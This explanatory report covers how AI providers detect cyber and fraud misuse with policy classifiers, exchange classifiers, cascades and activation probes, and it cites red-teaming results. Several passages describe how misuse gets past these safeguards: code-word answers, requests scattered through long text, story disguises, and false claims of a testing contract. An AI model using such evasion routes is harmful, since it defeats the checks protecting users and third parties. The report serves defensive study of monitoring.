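Defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, and both use much the same skills. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla's Firefox team used an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to identify 271 flaws, which it then fixed in a single version of the browser. An earlier Claude model had helped the team find 22 security-sensitive flaws. Google also uses AI to find flaws and has a separate system, CodeMender, to repair them.

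Engineers often need to know whether a suspected flaw can be exploited. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, tested Mythos on parts of its own infrastructure. The model could combine several minor flaws into a more serious one and write code to check whether an attacker could exploit the result. Such a demonstration helps an engineer decide what to fix first. *CyberDualEval* places this kind of material between a safe explanation and a working attack. If a model refused every demonstration, the engineer would have a longer list of suspected flaws and less idea of which ones mattered.

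The downside of restricting these skills became a political question in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic temporarily disabled both models for everyone. Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions, because losing access could slow the people who fix flaws. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech and former White House adviser, compared the order to US limits on encryption exports in the 1990s. He argued that banks and other critical services should have the best AI for checking their own systems, and that weaker protection for US allies would also harm the United States.

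Restrictions can also burden defenders more than attackers, who have other ways to get help. Google does not believe that the criminals with the zero-day exploit used Gemini, and the Chinese-language operators OpenAI described also looked into DeepSeek, a Chinese model. But attackers don't treat all models as interchangeable. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, and so probably wasn't satisfied with the alternatives. Keeping the strongest models from attackers therefore probably does some good, even if they can still use other models.

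The benefit to defenders also depends on whether people install the patch for a flaw, since a patch protects only those who do. The automated attack system in Google's November report exploited flaws that already had patches. Faster discovery could even harm organisations that are slow to update, because attackers can study the patched software to find the flaw. This is a reason to speed up patching, but it weakens any simple claim that equal access to AI helps attackers and defenders equally.

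Mozilla and Cloudflare were checking software they controlled, so permission was easy to establish. Permission is harder to establish for independent researchers, who often work under bug-bounty programmes, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay for the ones they report. One extortionist in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies that this person had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, a check of the extortionist's record would have found two payments for legitimate security work.

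## From a usage policy to a text classifier

A usage policy forbids purposes, such as defrauding people or breaking into their computers. A text classifier has only text to work from, so the provider has to turn the policy into questions that can be answered from text alone. The provider decides which kinds of request count as harmful, then either labels many examples or writes out rules for a model to apply directly. Either way, the provider has to decide cases that the policy leaves open.

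### Sorting requests into categories

In November 2026, Reflection AI, which develops a model called Beam, published one way to turn a usage policy into a text classifier. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) sorts hacking techniques from two public catalogues into three groups. Purely defensive techniques, such as developing a patch, are always harmless. Purely offensive ones, such as releasing a worm (malware that spreads by itself), are always harmful. Techniques with both uses, such as penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system, are harmful only when the purpose is offensive or malicious.

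Anthropic described a four-part scheme for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. It splits the middle group into high-risk and low-risk dual use.

| Activity | Alfano and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Patching known flaws | Always harmless | Benign, so allowed |
| Scanning public systems | Depends on purpose | Low-risk dual use, often allowed but with a large fraction blocked |
| Penetration testing | Depends on purpose | High-risk dual use, blocked |
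| Stealing login details | Always harmful | High-risk dual use, blocked |
| Releasing a worm | Always harmful | Prohibited, so blocked |

The schemes differ most on penetration testing. Anthropic agrees that the legitimate and harmful cases differ only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. But its classifiers can't determine either, so the company intends to block the whole category until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The classifiers then only have to identify the activity, which is usually clear from the text, rather than its purpose. Because this also blocks honest testers, Anthropic's usage policy states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

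Even the "always harmful" category depends partly on a judgement about consequences. Alfano and colleagues put the theft of login details in that category, while Anthropic lists it among the things testers do during a valid assessment. Anthropic's prohibited category includes evading security software. Anthropic admits that defenders do this regularly, but blocks it because the potential harm is so high.

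One of Anthropic's boundaries also changes over time. The company tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but lets it find the rest. A request could therefore become acceptable when a competitor releases a better model, and earlier training examples that labelled it a violation would then be wrong.

### Labelling a session

The three groups guided Reflection AI's choice of scenarios, but they don't determine the labels. To produce training data, the researchers had one AI model try to get another to help with a goal, and the second model sometimes refused. A refusal is harmless however bad the goal was, so one label for the whole session would be misleading. Alfano and colleagues label each session in pieces instead:

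1. A model reads the whole session and divides it into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It chooses the boundaries from candidates based on paragraphs, sentences and the structure of any code.
2. For each chunk, a model works through a fixed series of questions about the cyber policy, using the session up to that point. Each answer determines which question comes next.
3. When the model is unsure of an answer, it moves to more specific questions or follows both possible answers.
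4. The chunk gets a label only if every path the model followed ends in the same verdict. Otherwise it stays unlabelled.

Suppose a user asks an agent to scan a company's network, and one of the questions is whether the owner has agreed to the scan. If the session includes a convincing contract, the model answers yes and labels the chunk harmless. If the session contains no evidence either way, the model follows both answers, reaches opposite verdicts and leaves the chunk unlabeled.

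Chunk size affects what counts as a mistake. When a chunk includes both an agent's reasoning and the action that follows, an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct, but it would count as false if the label covered only the action.

AI models produced all of these labels, and some are probably wrong. The researchers examined chunks that their detector had flagged but that were labeled harmless, in sessions that contained harm elsewhere. Many of these chunks seemed harmful, but the researchers left the labels and the published results unchanged. The detector may therefore raise somewhat fewer false alarms than its score suggests. But this check covered only flagged chunks, so it could not find harm that both the detector and the labels missed.

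### The cases that drop out

An unlabelled chunk still provides context during training, but the detector gets no correction for how it scores that chunk. The detector must therefore extrapolate from clear cases to unclear ones. Because the test also excludes unlabelled chunks, nobody measures how well it does so.

Suppose that 90 of 100 requests are clear and 10 are ambiguous. If the test leaves out the ambiguous ones, a detector that judges 95% of the clear ones correctly will get a published score of 95%. If a full investigation of the users would show that it is right about only half of the ambiguous ones, its accuracy on all 100 requests is 90.5%. The gap widens as the share of ambiguous requests grows, and that share may be large for fraud.

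The direct loss in Reflection AI's test data was 99 unlabeled chunks out of 117,290, or fewer than one in a thousand. However, 80 of the 99 were users' requests in the deployment data, which is the closest to what a provider has to deal with, even though the synthetic sessions and purchased data also contained thousands of requests.

Reaching a verdict on more than 99.9% of chunks doesn't show that ambiguity is rare. The security experts who scored the demonstrations in *CyberDualEval* often disagreed, though that benchmark concentrates on borderline material. The procedure has probably settled many doubtful cases by rule. For example, in their prompt for a related test, Alfano and colleagues specify that calling something an exercise is not a blanket exception. Such rules make the labels consistent, but they don't show whether a particular user was really doing an exercise.

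Researchers can also remove ambiguity before labelling starts. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) had a model write thousands of conversations for training a cyber-harm classifier, and told it to avoid grey areas when inventing scenarios. A stronger model then graded the conversations, and the researchers used the grades to filter out 6,710 of 53,333, about one in eight. Some of these were presumably poor examples, but those whose grade didn't match their intended label may well have been hard cases. Clean data suited the researchers' purpose of comparing training methods. A provider that trained a classifier this way would show it few of the ambiguous requests that make fraud and malware hard to detect.

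### Written rules or labelled examples

A provider can skip most of the labelling by prompting a general-purpose model with the policy and the text to judge. The alternative is to train a classifier on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy, but infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The provider therefore has to retrain the classifier to change the rule, whereas with a prompted model it only has to edit the prompt. Anthropic uses both prompted and specially trained models.

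OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models built to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. They return a verdict and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI recommends them for harms that change quickly, subjects too nuanced for a small classifier, and cases where good examples are scarce. It is less inclined to recommend them where speed matters. Fraud fits at least the first two cases, since scammers change their stories and identifying a scam depends heavily on detail.

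In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it judged the text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model did so in 46.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Training a model to apply policies evidently helps, but OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy. Reasoning also used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches up to October 2025.

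Longer and more realistic policies are harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to write 1,000 conversations in ten domains, including fraud, and three policies for each conversation. The tested models had to list every rule that a conversation broke. The simplest policies contained independent rules, the next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed a similar structure in invented concepts that no model could know from training.

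| Policy | Fully correct, GPT-5.5 | Fully correct, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| Exceptions and conditions added | 35.3% | 2.0% |
| Invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% |

This test is strict, because a typical conversation broke about six rules and an answer with a single wrong or missing rule counted as wrong. A provider that only needs to know whether to block a request would probably get better results. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant parts of the policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. That approach takes more compute, because the model has to run once for every rule.

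Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception to a rule because one phrase seemed to fit it, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. A ban on break-ins with an exception for authorised testing has the same structure, so a criminal could exploit this mistake by claiming to have a testing contract.

Alfano and colleagues compared prompted general-purpose models with Reflection AI's trained activation probe on cyber misuse. They gave three models a prompt with 42 detailed policy questions and asked for a score from 0 to 100 for each chunk. The best model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found 72.7% of the harmful chunks, while the probe found 93.1%. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the same procedure labelled both its training data and the test data, so the probe could learn patterns specific to that procedure as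 well as the policy. On single requests from an outside benchmark, the prompted models separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

The prompted models also found harmful requests more easily than harmful answers. Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of the harmful requests but only 67.5% of the harmful answers. One likely reason is that a request often states an aim, while the answer may consist of commands that could serve several aims.

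Even a request can be misleading. In one synthetic session, a user asked an agent to make billing records unrecoverable and described this as a routine part of shutting down a system. Kimi K3 scored the request at 55, below its threshold of 63, so it did not flag it. The example was labeled harmful, but companies do wipe systems they no longer need, so a score near the middle was fairly sensible given the wording.

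### Training that carries over to new rules

Some researchers combine the two approaches by training a model on several policies and then giving it a new one. Meta did this with Llama Guard in 2023 and found that the model could apply criteria it had not been trained on. *SingGuard* (2026) starts from a default policy with more than 80 types of risk, and users can narrow, widen or replace this policy. Its training data pairs examples with different policies, so the correct label can change with the policy. *Jev-Guard* (2026) uses an editable tree of policies to judge AI agents' actions. It reports 93.72% accuracy on 7,033 cases, at an average of 58 milliseconds each for the classifier alone. In a trial with working agents, its permission check was faster than a general-purpose model acting as judge, but the agents completed fewer of their normal tasks.

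In May 2026 Martin and Roger, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, examined how well such training carries over to other tasks. They trained versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to answer a yes-or-no question about cyber harm, then asked them whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody had requested. Without any examples of the new task, the models gained 75% of the improvement they would have gained from direct training on it. Training on less closely related tasks, such as judging whether film reviews were positive, generally carried over less well.

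Data from a related subject also helped even when the researchers had examples of the new task. Results were still improving when they used 14 times as many cyber examples as examples of the task itself. A provider with few confirmed fraud cases might therefore benefit from training on examples of other kinds of deception, though Martin and Roger did not test fraud as a separate task.

They also found two ways the training could backfire. In what they call overflowing, a model trained to detect cyberattacks began to flag chemical harm and misinformation too, even though the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In sticking, the model failed to answer a new question and kept applying the old one. When asked whether the user was French, it answered yes to inputs containing the kinds of harm it had learned to detect, although it had answered correctly before the training.

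Sticking would be a serious problem for a provider that revises its policy. If the provider edited the prompt to allow authorised testing, a trained classifier might keep blocking testers under the old rule. The researchers saw sticking when the new rule applied to much the same conversations as the old one, as it would here. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The experiments covered only a few tasks and mostly one family of models, so it isn't clear how reliable the fix is elsewhere.

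### Harmful material in a long document

A good rule can still fail if the classifier applies it to the wrong stretch of text. A March 2026 study by Chu and colleagues shows how easily models can miss harmful passages attached to harmless tasks. When the task was translation, the nine models tested produced a harmful response for an average of 51.2% of the passages. For a typical passage, Qwen3 gave a harmful response on about four of the nine tasks, while Llama 3 did so on fewer than one in five passages across all nine tasks combined. Explicitly telling a model to check the material for safety substantially reduced harmful responses.

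Separate classifiers also missed harmful content. When the researchers placed harmful passages within longer harmless texts, the detection rates of four external safeguards fell by at least 25 percentage points. If a classifier gives a whole document a single score, the harmless text may outweigh the harmful passage. Labelling each chunk of the training text is a natural remedy because it teaches the classifier to locate the harmful part. However, the classifier then has to score a long document in many places, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

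Anyone who read the text in this study could see the harm. Two annotators labelled a sample of responses and agreed closely, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had also selected the passages with OpenAI's moderation tool, so the collection contains only harm that an existing classifier could recognise. Checking the content more carefully would not help detect a scammer's translated messages, which can be acceptable in both languages.

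### Input, output and exchange classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a written list of what an AI system may and may not help with. The first generation, from 2025, had an input classifier for the request and a separate output classifier that scored the answer without the request.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that that system added 23% to the cost of computing and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* instead describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. The two descriptions aren't equivalent, because some of the refused traffic could have been harmful. Even at this low rate, the refusals and the added cost together limited where the company could use the system.

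Scoring the request and the answer separately could also miss misuse. If a user gets the model to answer in code words, the answer can look innocent when it is scored without the request. A user can also scatter a request through a long text, so that it becomes recognisable only when the model starts to answer.

To reduce this problem, an exchange classifier first checks the request alone, then scores the request and the partial answer together at intervals, so the provider can stop an answer partway through. In Anthropic's red-teaming, serious weaknesses turned up less than half as often as with separate classifiers for requests and answers. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the requests.

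The same design should help with dual-use code, because a worrying answer may seem less so when read with a request from someone who is clearly repairing their own software. It helps much less when the request and the answer are both ordinary, as with the payment notice.

### The two-stage cascade

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier screens everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, and only the larger one can cause a refusal. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't bother the user, so Anthropic can set a low threshold there and accept many false alarms.

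About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first classifier was roughly a third of the size and cost of the second. If the second costs one unit per exchange, then for every 100 exchanges the first stage costs about 33 units and the second about 10. Because the first classifier reads every exchange, it accounts for about 77% of the total cost, even though it is cheaper per exchange.

| System | Computing cost, with separate classifiers as 100 | Production traffic refused |
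|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |

The separate classifiers in this comparison refused far less than the 0.38% reported for the original system. Different thresholds may explain this, since the researchers set both the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The table therefore shows the effect of the design better than a comparison with the 0.38% figure would.

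The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, but part of that saving came from Anthropic's move to newer models and more efficient software. The updated second-stage classifier by itself would have cut compute threefold. Another provider that put a small classifier in front of its existing one would probably save less. Anthropic's final system reduced compute further by using an activation probe as the first stage.

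OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier picks out conversations on those subjects, and then Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, reviews them against a detailed policy. Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of an attempt to get harmful help rather than for a subject.

### From weapons to fraud and malware

Anthropic trained and tested the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these weapons, the subject of a request is often enough to decide whether to block it. The chemical rule in Martin and Roger's prompts covers any conversation about making, acquiring or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, whoever is asking. By contrast, their cyber rule, which also covers phishing and scams, blocks unauthorised attacks but allows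 security training and tests for clients.

The cyber rule can only go by what users say. It treats a lack of stated authorisation as a sign of harm, and a mention of "my system" or a client as a sign of innocence. An honest tester who forgets to mention their authorisation would therefore look more suspicious than a criminal who invents one. Better training would make the classifier apply the rule more consistently, but users could still lie to it.

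The engineering can transfer more easily, because chunk labels, exchange classifiers and cascades don't depend on any particular subject. But a cascade saves less when its first stage can dismiss less traffic. Few conversations concern dangerous biology, so a first-stage filter for that subject can dismiss most traffic. A filter for business letters or programming would send a large share to the second stage. With the costs in the example above, raising that share from 10% to 50% would nearly double the total cost, from 43 units to 83. Above about two-thirds, it would be cheaper to drop the first stage and run the large classifier on everything.

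A first stage that detected signs of fraud rather than business letters would avoid this problem, but only if the text contained such signs. Fake tax demands do, but the friendly opening of a romance scam has few.

Malware is easier to classify than fraud because more of it has a recognisable function. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to block all malware development, including modification and debugging, whatever the user's purpose. This inconveniences some defenders, but a classifier has a fair chance of identifying malware development correctly. The approach works less well for functions that malware shares with ordinary software, such as remote administration and file handling, because banning them would affect almost every programmer.

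Providers have fewer functions to ban when the misuse is fraud. They can write rules against fake identity documents or imitation login pages, because these are suspicious in themselves. But a supplier and an impostor can request identical invoice reminders, and a stricter classifier threshold would block both. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another cyber element, though Anthropic says that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects.

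## Probes that read a model's internal activations

An activation probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, so running it on every word adds little computation. But the provider has to train it for a particular model, and the probe can do much worse on traffic that differs from its training data.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (5,120 numbers in Reflection AI's Beam), and the next layer takes these as input. Activations depend on the earlier text as well as the token itself, so the word "key" has different activations in a conversation about encryption than in one about front doors.

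A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. It then turns the total into a probability:

zₜ = w · xₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. If there were only two activations, 3 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and 2 and a constant of 1, the score would be 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. The second line is the logistic function, which turns this score into a probability of 62%. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 4 gives 98% and a score of −4 gives 2%.

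The provider trains the probe by running labelled text through the model, recording the activations and adjusting the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. This doesn't change the model itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation needed to monitor Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. For each token, a probe on all of the model's layers would use about 188,000 activations and need about 377,000 arithmetic operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

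In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being protected. Anthropic's later probes did better, partly because the company changed how it averaged the probes' scores and trained their weights.

### Averaging and the training loss

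A single harmless token can get a high score by chance. To avoid flagging such spikes, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of the latest 16 tokens during training:

aₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token in a 16-token window scores 4 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 3%. Without averaging, the high-scoring token alone would give 98%. A harmful passage should produce high scores at many neighbouring tokens, so its average stays high. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a moving average that mixes each new score with the previous average, because this requires storing only one number.

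Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the probabilities are. The usual loss at one token is −ln p if the label is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. But Anthropic's labels cover whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one open with the same polite sentence, the usual loss pushes the probability for that sentence towards 50%, even though the sentence is harmless in both.

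The researchers fix this by giving the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

vₜ = exp(aₜ/τ) / Σ exp(aₛ/τ)

Loss = Σ vₜ × (loss at token t)

The first sum runs over all the scored tokens, so the weights vₜ add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and Anthropic set it to 1.

The table shows the calculation for five tokens, with a window of two instead of 16 to keep the numbers small. The first token has no earlier token to average with, so the loss excludes it.

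| Token | Score | Average of latest two | Probability | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | | | |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 27% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 88% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 98% | 87.5% |

If the label is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.04, compared with 1.13 for a plain average over the four tokens. The low probabilities at the start add almost nothing to the weighted loss, so training doesn't push the probe to treat an innocent opening as harmful. If the label is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.77, compared with 1.63 for a plain average, so training strongly discourages the false alarm at the end. The large penalty makes sense because one flag is enough to stop the rest of an answer.

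Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from its red-teaming on weapons. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together worked best. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer.

### A probe and a text classifier decide together

On the same exchanges, the linear probe nearly matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to refuse requests based on its output alone.

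Combining the probe and the classifier gave better results than using either alone. They tended to rank the attacks differently, so one could often catch what the other missed. Two text classifiers agreed more and gained less from being combined. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights using the test data itself, which probably overstates the combination's performance slightly, but equal weights worked almost as well.

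The final *Constitutional Classifiers++* system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model generates its answer. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. Otherwise the text classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give a combined score of 0.65, or a probability of 66%. In Anthropic's earlier cascade, the first stage only determined which exchanges went to the second. Here its score also counts toward the final decision, with slightly more than half the weight.

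Anthropic tested the system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, where a safeguard runs without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, slightly more than the earlier cascade's 0.036%. The 0.05% includes both correct flags and mistakes.

The system needed about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the earlier cascade. A newer classifier and more efficient software had already cut computation threefold, so the probe probably accounts for a factor of about 14 of the 40-fold saving.

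Red-teamers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 against the earlier cascade. One discovery is too little evidence to establish that the new system is stronger, but the saving evidently didn't come from an obvious loss of protection.

### Long inputs and unfamiliar traffic

Anthropic's tests covered weapons, with inputs cut off at 20,000 tokens. Google's January 2026 study covered cyberattacks and inputs of up to about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly using short prompts, then tested them on several kinds of traffic that differed from the training data.

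The long inputs contained harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of ordinary code. Averaging token scores over the whole input fails badly here. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and the other 899,900 each score −1, the average is still almost −1. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but with a million tokens, there are many chances for a harmless one to score too high.

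Google selected a compromise design based on an attention probe, which computes a weighted average across tokens and learns from the activations which tokens to weight most. The design computes this average separately for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
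| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long inputs made the ordinary attention probe work well too, but it raised the training cost 22-fold because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The selected probe performed nearly as well after training only on short inputs. Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs with a language model, to try about 2,500 designs, one of which did about as well as the selected probe.

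Better averaging helped less with other kinds of traffic. The selected probe missed 26% of test conversations that began innocently and became harmful over several turns, even though its training data included similar conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt missed 14%. When an AI model had disguised the harmful requests as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. But no detector was best on every kind of traffic. The probe missed only 2% of attacks that used published ways of getting around safeguards, while Flash missed 9%.

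The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high and otherwise passes the case to the language model. The cascade passed on about 8% of cases and had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, however, so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

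Letting the probe raise some flags on its own is riskier than Anthropic's arrangement, in which every refusal also involves the text classifier. A cascade that forwards only uncertain cases won't correct any confident mistakes the probe makes on unfamiliar traffic.

Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the paper doesn't report how they perform on live traffic. The study also examined only users' inputs, so it didn't test whether a probe can detect the point at which an answer becomes harmful.

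### The Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI designed its Iris Cyber Probe to find that point in long agent sessions, where a model may run commands for hours. A single command can depend on something the user wrote much earlier. A linear probe with a 16-token window uses that context only to the extent that the current activations reflect it, so the Iris Cyber Probe adds its own memory.

At each token, the probe processes Beam's activations in three steps:

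1. It compresses the 5,120 activations at one layer into 64 numbers.
2. It uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, which it carries from token to token and resets to zero for each new conversation.
3. It computes a weighted sum of the memory and turns that into a probability with the logistic function.

The probe has 349,697 parameters. The compression accounts for 327,680 of them (5,120 × 64), so the memory adds little to the probe's size.

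Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 conversations containing 1,041,072 chunks that AI models had labelled harmful or harmless. A little over half of the conversations were deployment data, and the rest were synthetic or came from vendors. The training loss is similar to Anthropic's, but it applies to each chunk separately and concentrates more on the highest scores.

The researchers set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's assistance, so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set would raise a flag. They set the prompted text monitors' thresholds the same way. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, the monitor that found the largest number of harmful chunks.

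| Main test set | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |

The two methods have similar accuracy on whole sessions, so the probe's main advantage is in locating the harm within a session. A provider that only wanted a list of suspicious sessions to review would gain little accuracy from the probe, though the probe would use much less computation. Finding the harmful chunk matters more when the provider wants to stop an agent before it runs a harmful command and then let it continue with harmless work.

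The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, which makes its lead of 20 percentage points look somewhat larger than it is. But most of those flags came in sessions that contained harm elsewhere, and some of the labels in those sessions seem to be wrong. In entirely harmless sessions, the probe flagged only 0.8% of chunks. It also separated harmful from harmless chunks better than Kimi K3 across false-positive rates up to 10%.

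A stricter threshold reduced the probe's recall. When the researchers allowed flags on only 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe found 65.0% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 found 27.7%. The probe outperformed Kimi K3 at both thresholds, but a provider that can tolerate few false alarms should not expect it to catch 93% of harmful chunks.

Another weakness is that some flags come late. In the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first flag came before the first harmful chunk in 10%, within it in 56%, and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no flag. A late flag can still prevent further harm, but it can't undo a command the agent has already run.

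### What improved the probe

The Iris Cyber Probe's memory mainly helped it find harmful chunks. A similar probe without a memory found 83.3% of them, ten percentage points fewer, but it flagged 92.7% of harmful sessions, only slightly fewer than the Iris Cyber Probe. Other designs with a memory did about as well as the Iris Cyber Probe, so the kind of memory may not matter much.

Alfano and colleagues also compared matching probes trained on chunk labels and on a single label per session. They scored detection at false-positive rates of up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chunk labels were better for locating harmful requests (0.900 against 0.641), while session labels were slightly better for identifying harmful sessions (0.958 against 0.947). The best labels therefore depend on whether the provider wants to interrupt an answer or select sessions for review.

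Reflection AI's probe with a memory was still improving after training on all one million labelled chunks, whereas Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available exchanges. The two studies differ in subject and labels, but a probe with a memory has more to learn. Reflection AI's own simpler probe also gained less from additional data when locating harm.

The kind of training data also affected the scores. A probe trained only on synthetic sessions scored 0.937 on new synthetic sessions but 0.698 on the deployment and vendor data. Training on a similar amount of mixed data raised the score on deployment and vendor data to 0.836 and barely reduced the score on synthetic sessions. A provider that tested its probe only on synthetic sessions would have missed the weaker performance on the other data.

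Alfano and colleagues describe a probe that Alex Makelov and other OpenAI researchers published in November 2026. It averages over tokens with learned weights, like Google's attention probes, and its training labels apply to whole turns of a conversation. In Reflection AI's test, a probe with a related design flagged 88.4% of the harmful chunks and 16.7% of the harmless ones. Reflection AI built and trained its version differently, so these results don't measure the performance of OpenAI's own probe.

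OpenAI also uses probes to monitor its own models for unauthorised behaviour, which is a different problem from misuse by customers. The probes are the first layer of the monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), and SecurityWeek reports that they run on every token a model generates.

### Where text monitors did better

The Iris Cyber Probe lost its advantage on single requests. Alfano and colleagues used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, a set of security tests from Meta, and kept the thresholds from the main test. The probe flagged 78.7% of the harmful requests and 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 flagged 75.5% and 2.9%.

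At the stricter setting, the probe flagged 67.6% of the harmful requests and Kimi K3 flagged 57.6%. But the probe also flagged about 15 of the 750 harmless requests, while Kimi K3 flagged one. All three text monitors separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe did at false-positive rates below 10%. An isolated request has no earlier conversation for the probe to use, and it differs from the long agent sessions that made up most of the probe's training data.

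Text monitors also raised fewer false alarms than the probe on everyday programming. Of 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding work, the probe flagged about 18 (0.56%). The text monitor Kimi K3 flagged one, and another, GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged none.

This comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because it scored every token, which gave it many chances to raise a false alarm in a long session. The text monitors usually scored each session only once. Checking continuously would have given them more chances to be wrong. Still, a provider reviewing finished sessions could use a text monitor to score each one once.

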